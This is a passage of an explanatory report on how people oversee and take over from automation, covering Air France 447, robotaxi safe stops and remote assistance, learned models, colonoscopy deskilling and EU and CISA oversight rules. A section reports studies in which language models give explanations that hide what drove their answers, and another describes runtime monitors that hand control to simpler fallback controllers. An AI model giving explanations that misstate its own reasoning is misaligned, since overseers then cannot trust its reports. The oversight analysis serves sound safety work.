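A short-lived fault caused the handover. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, so the computers received conflicting readings. The autopilot disconnected because it could not use this data, and the flight controls switched from normal law to alternate law, a fallback mode that no longer prevented a stall. The pilot flying had to work out why the autopilot had disconnected while steadying an aircraft that now rolled more readily when he moved the stick. The other co-pilot soon announced, correctly, that they had lost the speeds and were in alternate law, but neither man used this information to form a plan.

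The pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed almost 3,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had stalled and was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. The airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most. If the crew had kept the nose and the thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely until the readings recovered.

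The stall warning then became misleading. The computers rejected airspeeds below 60 knots as invalid, which silenced the warning even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

The BEA's 2012 final report attributed the accident to the crew, their training and the design of the aircraft. It found that the pilot flying made inappropriate control inputs, that his colleague was late to notice the aircraft leaving its flight path, that the pilot flying then did not correct this enough, and that the crew never recognised the stall. They also did not connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure. The BEA thought that surprise had badly weakened their cooperation.

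Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude, where an aircraft handles differently, and both had little experience of stall warnings. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the airspeeds disagreed, though the computers had detected it. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and reappeared several times and may have encouraged the co-pilot who was flying to keep the nose up. Pilots could also find it hard to understand what alternate law had taken away.

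Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and come through safely, so the BEA was right to include the pilots' actions among the causes. But many of those crews had not followed the procedure either, which suggests that the two co-pilots were not unusual in failing to recognise the problem. The BEA recommended more training in manual flying at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall directly.

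### Keeping manual skills

Bainbridge warned that people who mostly supervise would lose the skills they need to take over. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in a 2014 study. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

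Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This does not prove that mind-wandering caused the poorer performance, since less able pilots may also find it harder to concentrate.

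In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported on 126 randomly selected airline pilots who each flew a manual approach in a simulator without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

The two results are compatible because Casner's team judged whether the flying was acceptable, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations. A skill can fade measurably and still be good enough for an ordinary flight. Neither study fully reproduced the conditions on Air France 447, where a pilot had to fly by hand while frightened and unsure what had failed. An earlier study by Casner's team, from 2013, came closer. Airline pilots handled stalls and other emergencies well when these occurred as practised, but much less consistently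 when the emergencies were unexpected.

Regulators recommend that pilots practice manual flying but don't specify how much. The FAA urged airlines in 2013 to encourage it when conditions allow, and repeated the advice in *Flightpath Management*, a 2022 circular. Europe's aviation regulator has given similar advice. Since 2019, American airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall, skills the crew of Air France 447 needed.

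The closest thing to a minimum for flying by hand is a US rule that airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Pilots can meet it with the autopilot on for nearly all of each flight. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether its advice was working.

The evidence that recent practice helps is fairly good, but it comes from comparing long-haul and short-haul crews, who also differ in their aircraft and schedules. A firm answer would require a trial that assigned similar pilots to different amounts of practice and tested them months later. Until someone runs one, any fixed interval between practice sessions is a matter of judgement, though a few flights a month, with little hand-flying in each, appears too little to keep pilots at their most accurate.

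What pilots practise probably matters as much as how often. Pilots who turn off the autopilot and follow the flight director practise controlling the aircraft by hand, but the computer still determines where it should go. To practise the skills that Casner's pilots had lost, pilots also have to fly without the flight director and the map, and diagnose unannounced failures in a simulator.

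## Automatic safe stops and remote help

A driverless taxi has nobody aboard who can take over. When it detects that it cannot continue, it must choose a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop), reach it by itself and then contact a remote worker for help. If the system is only uncertain how to proceed, the car may request guidance from the remote worker first and wait in place for the answer.

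### Choosing where to stop

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, sorted its cars' faults into five "degraded states". Cruise (2024) included the scheme in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services.

| State | What still works | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything that matters for driving | Carries on until the end of the day |
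| 2 | Driving, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Driving, but less reliably | Pulls over at the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | The backup driving system and part of the main one | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions before parking |
| 5 | The main driving system has failed completely | Stops quickly in its lane |

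The worse the fault, the fewer places the car can stop. A car in the fifth state may come to rest in a fast lane or on a level crossing and stay there until a crew collects it. Even a car that can still steer may stop somewhere unsafe, because a sensor fault that forces it to stop can also prevent it from detecting what is around it.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal paused in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the crash from the Cruise car's data.

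| Time relative to the Cruise car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s after | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s after | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
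| 5.8 s after | A mismatch between its wheels triggers an immediate stop | |
| 8.8 s after | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The automated car could have missed her only if it had started braking as soon as she landed in the lane. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

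The Cruise car moved again because its software misidentified where on the car the impact occurred. Just before the collision, the laser sensors it used to locate objects could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software classified the crash as a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after this kind of side collision it tried to get out of traffic by stopping in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

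To respond differently, the collision software needed the woman's location. Better recognition of her as a person would not have changed the response, because the software already treated every small object as a possible person. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because it registered a fault when one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others.

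A remote worker could not have prevented the dragging, because the car paused for only about 0.05 seconds before pulling over. The dragging would not have happened under a rule that a car must stay put after possibly hitting a person until someone has looked at the scene. This rule would also make cars block traffic after harmless bumps, but a blocked lane is usually the smaller risk.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Its representatives played, or tried to play, a video that showed it but did not point it out, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

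Cruise then paused its operations nationwide and recalled its software. According to Cruise, nine people left in December, and the chief executive also left. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and found no proof of intent to mislead. But the firm did not interview the regulators, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

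### Advising a car and driving it

Remote workers can either give a car guidance or drive it. A worker giving guidance might suggest a route around an obstruction, while the car continues to steer and avoid collisions. A remote driver controls the steering and brakes over a network, so delays are more dangerous. During a delay of a quarter of a second, a car going 30 mph travels more than three metres.

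Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, says its remote workers only advise. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, in which some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. By February 2026 they had done this only in training.

That month, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). About half were in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars need help. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often their cars do, and they refused to say, according to his office.

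### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco turned off many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

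Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of two minutes or more where the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo noted that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

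The consequences were serious in a few cases. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. At the substation where the power cut began, firefighters had to move a third car to make room for more crews. The city could not fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

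Waymo said requests began to rise well above normal levels at about 5 p.m., and it suspended service at about 5:55. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The city's records support his view, since firefighters encountered the car at the substation at about 2:20 and emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline at about 3. Suspending service did not clear the streets immediately, as reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

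The power cut also made recovery harder. It disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and left some of Waymo's own facilities without power. This was a common-cause failure, in which the same event increased the need for help and made it harder to provide.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

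### Why ordinary staffing fails

A short calculation shows how a queue like this forms. It uses Waymo's ratio of workers to cars, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose a company has 860 cars in a city and 20 remote workers. If each request takes one worker 30 seconds, the workers can answer 40 requests a minute.

| Situation | Requests per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, when each car asks once an hour | 14 | Almost no waiting |
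| Power cut, when each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving | 86 at first | Waits grow to about 11 minutes, with more than half the fleet stopped |
| The same power cut, when cars ask a quarter as often | 22 at first | Almost no waiting |

In the second row, the queue stops growing only because a car that is waiting for help can't send another request. By then, 460 cars are standing still and the other 400 are driving. Those 400 cars each request help every 10 minutes, which makes 40 requests a minute, the most the workers can handle.

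If all 860 cars requested help at once, the last would wait 21.5 minutes for an answer. Answering every request within two minutes would take 215 workers, almost 11 times the usual number. Borrowing workers from other cities would shorten the wait, but with 70 workers the last car would still wait more than six minutes, and no one would be left to answer requests from cars elsewhere.

Reducing the number of requests is therefore more practical than hiring enough remote workers for the worst day. Waymo's blackout marking is a sensible change, but it removes a human check from some junctions when traffic is most disorderly. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that the cars can handle such junctions, though remote workers had confirmed some of those crossings.

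The order in which workers respond to cars also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Workers may need to free one car before another can move, but a system that treats each car separately would not show them this. A car in front of an ambulance should also be handled first.

### Supervising ships and drones

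The calculation assumes that a worker can understand a car's problem in a few seconds. An operator ashore who has to take over a ship may need much longer to understand the situation.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes remote control, in which the operator handles the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Some supervisors follow the navigation data continuously and decide for themselves whether to take over, while others stay on standby until the system alerts them. An operator called from standby has to find out the ship's position, speed and heading, the wind and current, what nearby vessels are doing and what the automation was about to do. An officer on the bridge can see and feel some of this, but an operator ashore depends on sensors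 and a communications link for all of it. The review suggests that three-dimensional displays and small drones that scout ahead of the ship could help.

People usually have more time to respond on a ship than in a car, but a large ship can take a mile or more to stop. It then drifts with the wind and current unless it can anchor or hold its position with its engines. A suitable minimal risk condition may therefore be to continue slowly into open water, which requires working propulsion and steering.

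One person can closely follow only a small number of vehicles. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a headset that showed the site as a miniature model. The pilots could keep track of five to ten drones. With larger fleets, of up to 15, they tended to wait for alerts and react to them.

Six pilots are too few to establish a firm limit, and driving differs from inspecting a building. But a worker responsible for 43 cars probably couldn't follow them all, so most calls for help will reach someone who has not been watching that car. That person can handle a simple question at a junction but will need longer to understand a confusing emergency.

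### What emergency crews need

When a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters, who move it themselves.

This procedure depends on someone at the company answering. During the power cut, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher spent most of it on hold. Earlier, on one afternoon in June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

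Crews therefore need a phone line that someone answers immediately, even when the company's other workers are overwhelmed. They also need a way to release or disable the car at the scene without a phone network, protected by a key or code so that passers-by can't use it. Being able to disable the car matters as much as being able to move it, because rescuers may have to work under or beside it. At the Cruise crash, rescuers found the woman pinned under the car and had to be sure it would not move again.

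Keeping cars away from emergencies is better still. On the night of the power cut, the city sent robotaxi companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area of the building fire. By 5:43, a Waymo car was blocking the street. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but training is little help when nobody on the scene can move the car.

### Rules for vehicles with no driver

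San Francisco asked the Public Utilities Commission to require each company to have emergency plans that match the size of its fleet, test them with exercises, and provide data on where and for how long its cars stop. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety issue that needed new rules. The unanswered calls in June 2025 weaken that argument because they show that the hotline could fail without a citywide power cut.

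Since July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has required driverless cars to have a two-way voice link for emergency officials. Companies must also maintain a dedicated emergency phone line and, within two minutes of an official's request, direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. Texas announced rules on licensing and emergency plans after robotaxis blocked emergency crews there, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers.

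Remote help has had less regulation. In March 2026, companies were still deciding for themselves how much network delay was safe, Axios reported. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that include backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A backup centre would help if the main one lost power or its network connection, but it would need its own workers to handle a surge in requests.

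China has chosen a single national standard. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard* reports that it will be compulsory from 1 July 2027 for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, except for automated parking. It will therefore cover vehicles that can hand control back to a driver as well as those that must manage without one.

In November 2026, California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, and the company then suspended freeway trips nationwide. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one incident in which a car tried to drive past a police rolling roadblock, where patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. On 20 November, Waymo recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Automatic stops and calls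 for advice offer little protection in these situations if the car does not detect a problem.

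## When the automation is a learned model

Autopilots and cruise controls mostly follow rules that engineers wrote, but a learned model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's output fits a set of examples. Nobody writes down what the model should do in each situation, so engineers have no list of states to search like the one Rushby used for the MD-88's autopilot.

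Many working systems combine learned models with written rules. A car may use a learned model to recognise objects and written rules to decide when to brake. The display usually shows whether the automation is on and its targets, but seldom how well the learned model is performing.

### Limits without a mode change

When an Airbus drops to alternate law, its display shows the new mode. A learned model usually gives no such indication when it receives an unfamiliar input, and its output keeps the normal format.

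On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving in automated mode in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. Its sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and stopped using its record of her movement whenever the label changed. The designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The car stayed in automated mode throughout. The operator had been looking at a phone, and the first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit and killed Herzberg.

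Other models reach their limits more gradually. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Early in the covid pandemic, its daily alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43%, although they had 35% fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker. But nothing in the score showed nurses that their patients had become less like those in the training data.

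When a factory changes its production process, a model trained on data from the old process can become less accurate. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, calls this model drift. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* notes that opaque neural networks make a ship's actions hard to predict for remote operators and the crews of nearby vessels.

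In these cases, an operator can know which mode is active and still be wrong about what the model can handle, so the problem is not quite mode confusion. A display could help by flagging inputs that differ from the training data, but the detector is often a learned model too and will miss some of those inputs.

### Updates that change behaviour

Updating a model is closer to a true mode change. If two versions respond differently to the same situation, they are two modes in the sense used for Degani's cruise control, and an operator who does not know they differ can make the same kind of mistake.

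In October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to customers who were testing it. Some soon reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla found that a communication fault between two chips could make the neural networks run inconsistently and produce wrong estimates of other vehicles' speed. It withdrew the update and recalled 11,704 cars to correct the software. Drivers could look up the version number, but they could not learn from it that the car might now brake unnecessarily. The same would have been true if the fault had come from new training rather than from how the networks ran.

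### Explanations that do not predict

A language model's explanation of its answer is another output of the model, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer. Even a fluent explanation may therefore not solve the problem of missing feedback.

In 2024, Qiao Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, on 207 picture-based diagnosis questions from a medical journal. It chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors in the comparison. In 35.5% of the correct cases, however, its reasoning contained a mistake, most often about what the image showed. A doctor relying on that reasoning could not have predicted how the model would handle the next image.

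In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations match their behaviour. They gave the models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models' explanations may be more accurate, but an operator still needs to check an explanation against the model's behaviour before relying on it. CISA and its partners recommend exploring tools that explain AI decisions, but call it an open question whether these are good enough for industrial control.

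### A separate monitor and a simpler controller

Engineers can limit the harm a model does without understanding how the model works. Lui Sha described one way in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the process while a separately built monitor checks the result. If the process gets too close to an unsafe state, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers can analyse fully.

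The monitor must act while the simpler controller still has time to recover. Suppose that a learned model controls the flow into a chemical tank that overflows at 300 cm. The backup controller only closes the inlet valve. The monitor should switch to it at this level:

switching level = overflow level − fastest rise × (time between readings + time to close the valve) − sensor error

If the level can rise by 2 cm per second, the monitor takes a reading every second, the valve needs 10 seconds to close and the sensor may be wrong by 3 cm, the switching level is 300 − 2 × 11 − 3, or 275 cm. A monitor set to 295 cm would detect the problem correctly, but the tank could still overflow.

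The calculation does not depend on the learned model, so the protection still works when the model drifts or is updated. However, if the monitor and the model share one level sensor, a single fault can defeat both, as on the 737 MAX. The switch to the simpler controller is also an indirect mode transition, so the operator needs a clear signal that it has happened and why.

This method works best where danger is easy to measure, as with level, pressure or speed. No simple formula can check whether a shadow in the road is a person or whether a patch of bowel contains a polyp. A second learned model could check the first, but if both were trained on similar images, they may miss the same things.

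### Fixed limits, versions and stops

Fixed operating limits are a simpler version of the same idea. A valve controller can reject any command outside a set range, whichever model issued it. CISA and its partners advise operators to set safe operating bounds and decide in advance when poor performance should trigger a return to conventional automation. These limits block extreme commands but not harmful ones within the normal range.

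When a model is updated, operators need to know what has changed as well as the version number. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and list where their outputs differ. A notice that a car now brakes earlier for stationary lorries would be more useful to a driver than a version number. Operators should also be able to return to the previous version if the new one behaves badly.

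A stop control should not pass through the model. A language model may misinterpret a typed instruction to stop, but a switch that cuts the model's connection to the valves or motors works whatever the model produces. Stopping the model is safe only if something else can then control the process. In 2023, learned models flew the X-62A, a modified American F-16, in mock combat with pilots aboard who could switch them off and take over. The US research agency DARPA reported that the pilots never needed to.

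### The Polish colonoscopy study

A person can take over from a learned model only if they can still do the job themselves. Colonoscopy is a useful test case because doctors do the same task with and without AI, and hospitals record the results. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are polyps that can become cancerous. The AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

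Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the system. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

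Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or large.

The study did not randomise patients between the two periods. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that seasonal variation or a trend over time could explain the result. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly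 changed.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may instead have changed their habits. In a published reply to the study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when they had AI help. If the doctors had begun to wait for the AI's box, they might have kept doing so on days without AI.

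### The Norwegian trial

A later trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before and during their use of AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
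| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the "after" period | Doctors still used AI on other days | AI no longer in use |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Less experienced doctors | Not studied | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

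Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The adjusted Polish figure, 0.69, falls below that interval, so a lasting decline of that size is unlikely in the Norwegian group, though the two studies measured different outcomes.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between working with and without AI and fading once the AI has gone. Another possible explanation for the Norwegian results is that the experienced doctors never relied on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. Among the less experienced doctors, detection rose to 39.5% with AI, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after its removal, too few to show much about them individually.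 These doctors were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

In a reply to critics, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating. They also pointed out that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if it makes doctors in the comparison group perform worse. Across 20 such trials, AI raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the unaided detection rate had fallen by six percentage points in those trials too, that decline would account for most of the gain, but nobody has shown that it happened.

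Trainees face a different risk, which is that they may never develop an ability because AI did the work. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, the loss of an ability. The early evidence is mildly reassuring. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found better results later among doctors who had trained with AI, but the study had only six participants.

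Hospitals can protect these skills before there is a firm answer. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another reply to the Polish study, recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The separate records matter most because a hospital that tracks only the combined result would not notice a decline in doctors' unaided performance until the AI failed.

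### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight of this kind into law. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output.
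- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces that regulation, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in electricity and water supply. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices such as the colonoscopy systems.

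Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An older system could therefore lose its exemption when its model is retrained, if retraining counts as a significant change.

Article 14 will not apply directly to aircraft, cars, trains or marine equipment, which have their own safety laws. For aviation, EU authorities must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write new rules. The 2026 amendment gave machinery the same exemption from direct application, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

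### Guidance for industrial control

Industrial operators already have more detailed advice, though it is voluntary. On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Its firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they can produce plausible but false information.

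For other models, the agencies advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop and to make sure every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts should let the operator, not the supplier, decide when to disable AI features, and suppliers should disclose any sign that a product may give improper advice.

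To address lost skills, the guidance also recommends that staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses, and know what to do if the two disagree. This is more specific than Article 14, which requires that people can understand and override a system but sets no frequency for practice.

### When a right to override is not enough

Overriding a system takes time. The Uber operator had full authority to brake, but no one can respond to an alert that sounds 0.2 seconds before impact. The agencies acknowledge that problems can escalate before operators notice them when AI directly influences control. In such cases, a monitor or a fixed limit has to provide the protection.

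People also cannot override an output that the model never produced. The sepsis model raised no alert for the patients it missed, and the colonoscopy system draws no box around a polyp it misses. To catch these errors, people have to keep searching for themselves, a habit that the Polish study suggests may weaken. Article 14's requirement to notice unexpected performance covers missed cases in principle, but it is much harder to meet than a requirement for an override button.

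The duty on automation bias is also hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For instance, a supplier can warn doctors about the bias in the manual, but the hospital decides how many patients they must see in an hour.

### Real protection or a place to put the blame

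The best argument for human oversight is that people sometimes catch a model's errors. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because it produced so many false alerts. Staff could see the pattern over many patients, so no individual had to spot an error within seconds, and a committee had the authority to act. A doctor can also notice things missing from the model's data, such as a patient's appearance.

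Critics reply that many overseers have responsibility without real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After Herzberg's death, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly and failing to guard against complacency.

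In 2022, the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight such policies require, and that promising it makes flawed systems easier to adopt. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt it.

Green's proposal is also a fair test for safety-critical systems. The Uber operator was careless, but a company that leaves one person to watch an uneventful task for hours should expect lapses. Michigan's committee had the time, information and authority that the operator lacked. An organisation can find out which case its arrangements resemble by inserting known errors into ordinary work and counting how many its staff catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way by adding images of fake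 weapons to real X-ray scans.
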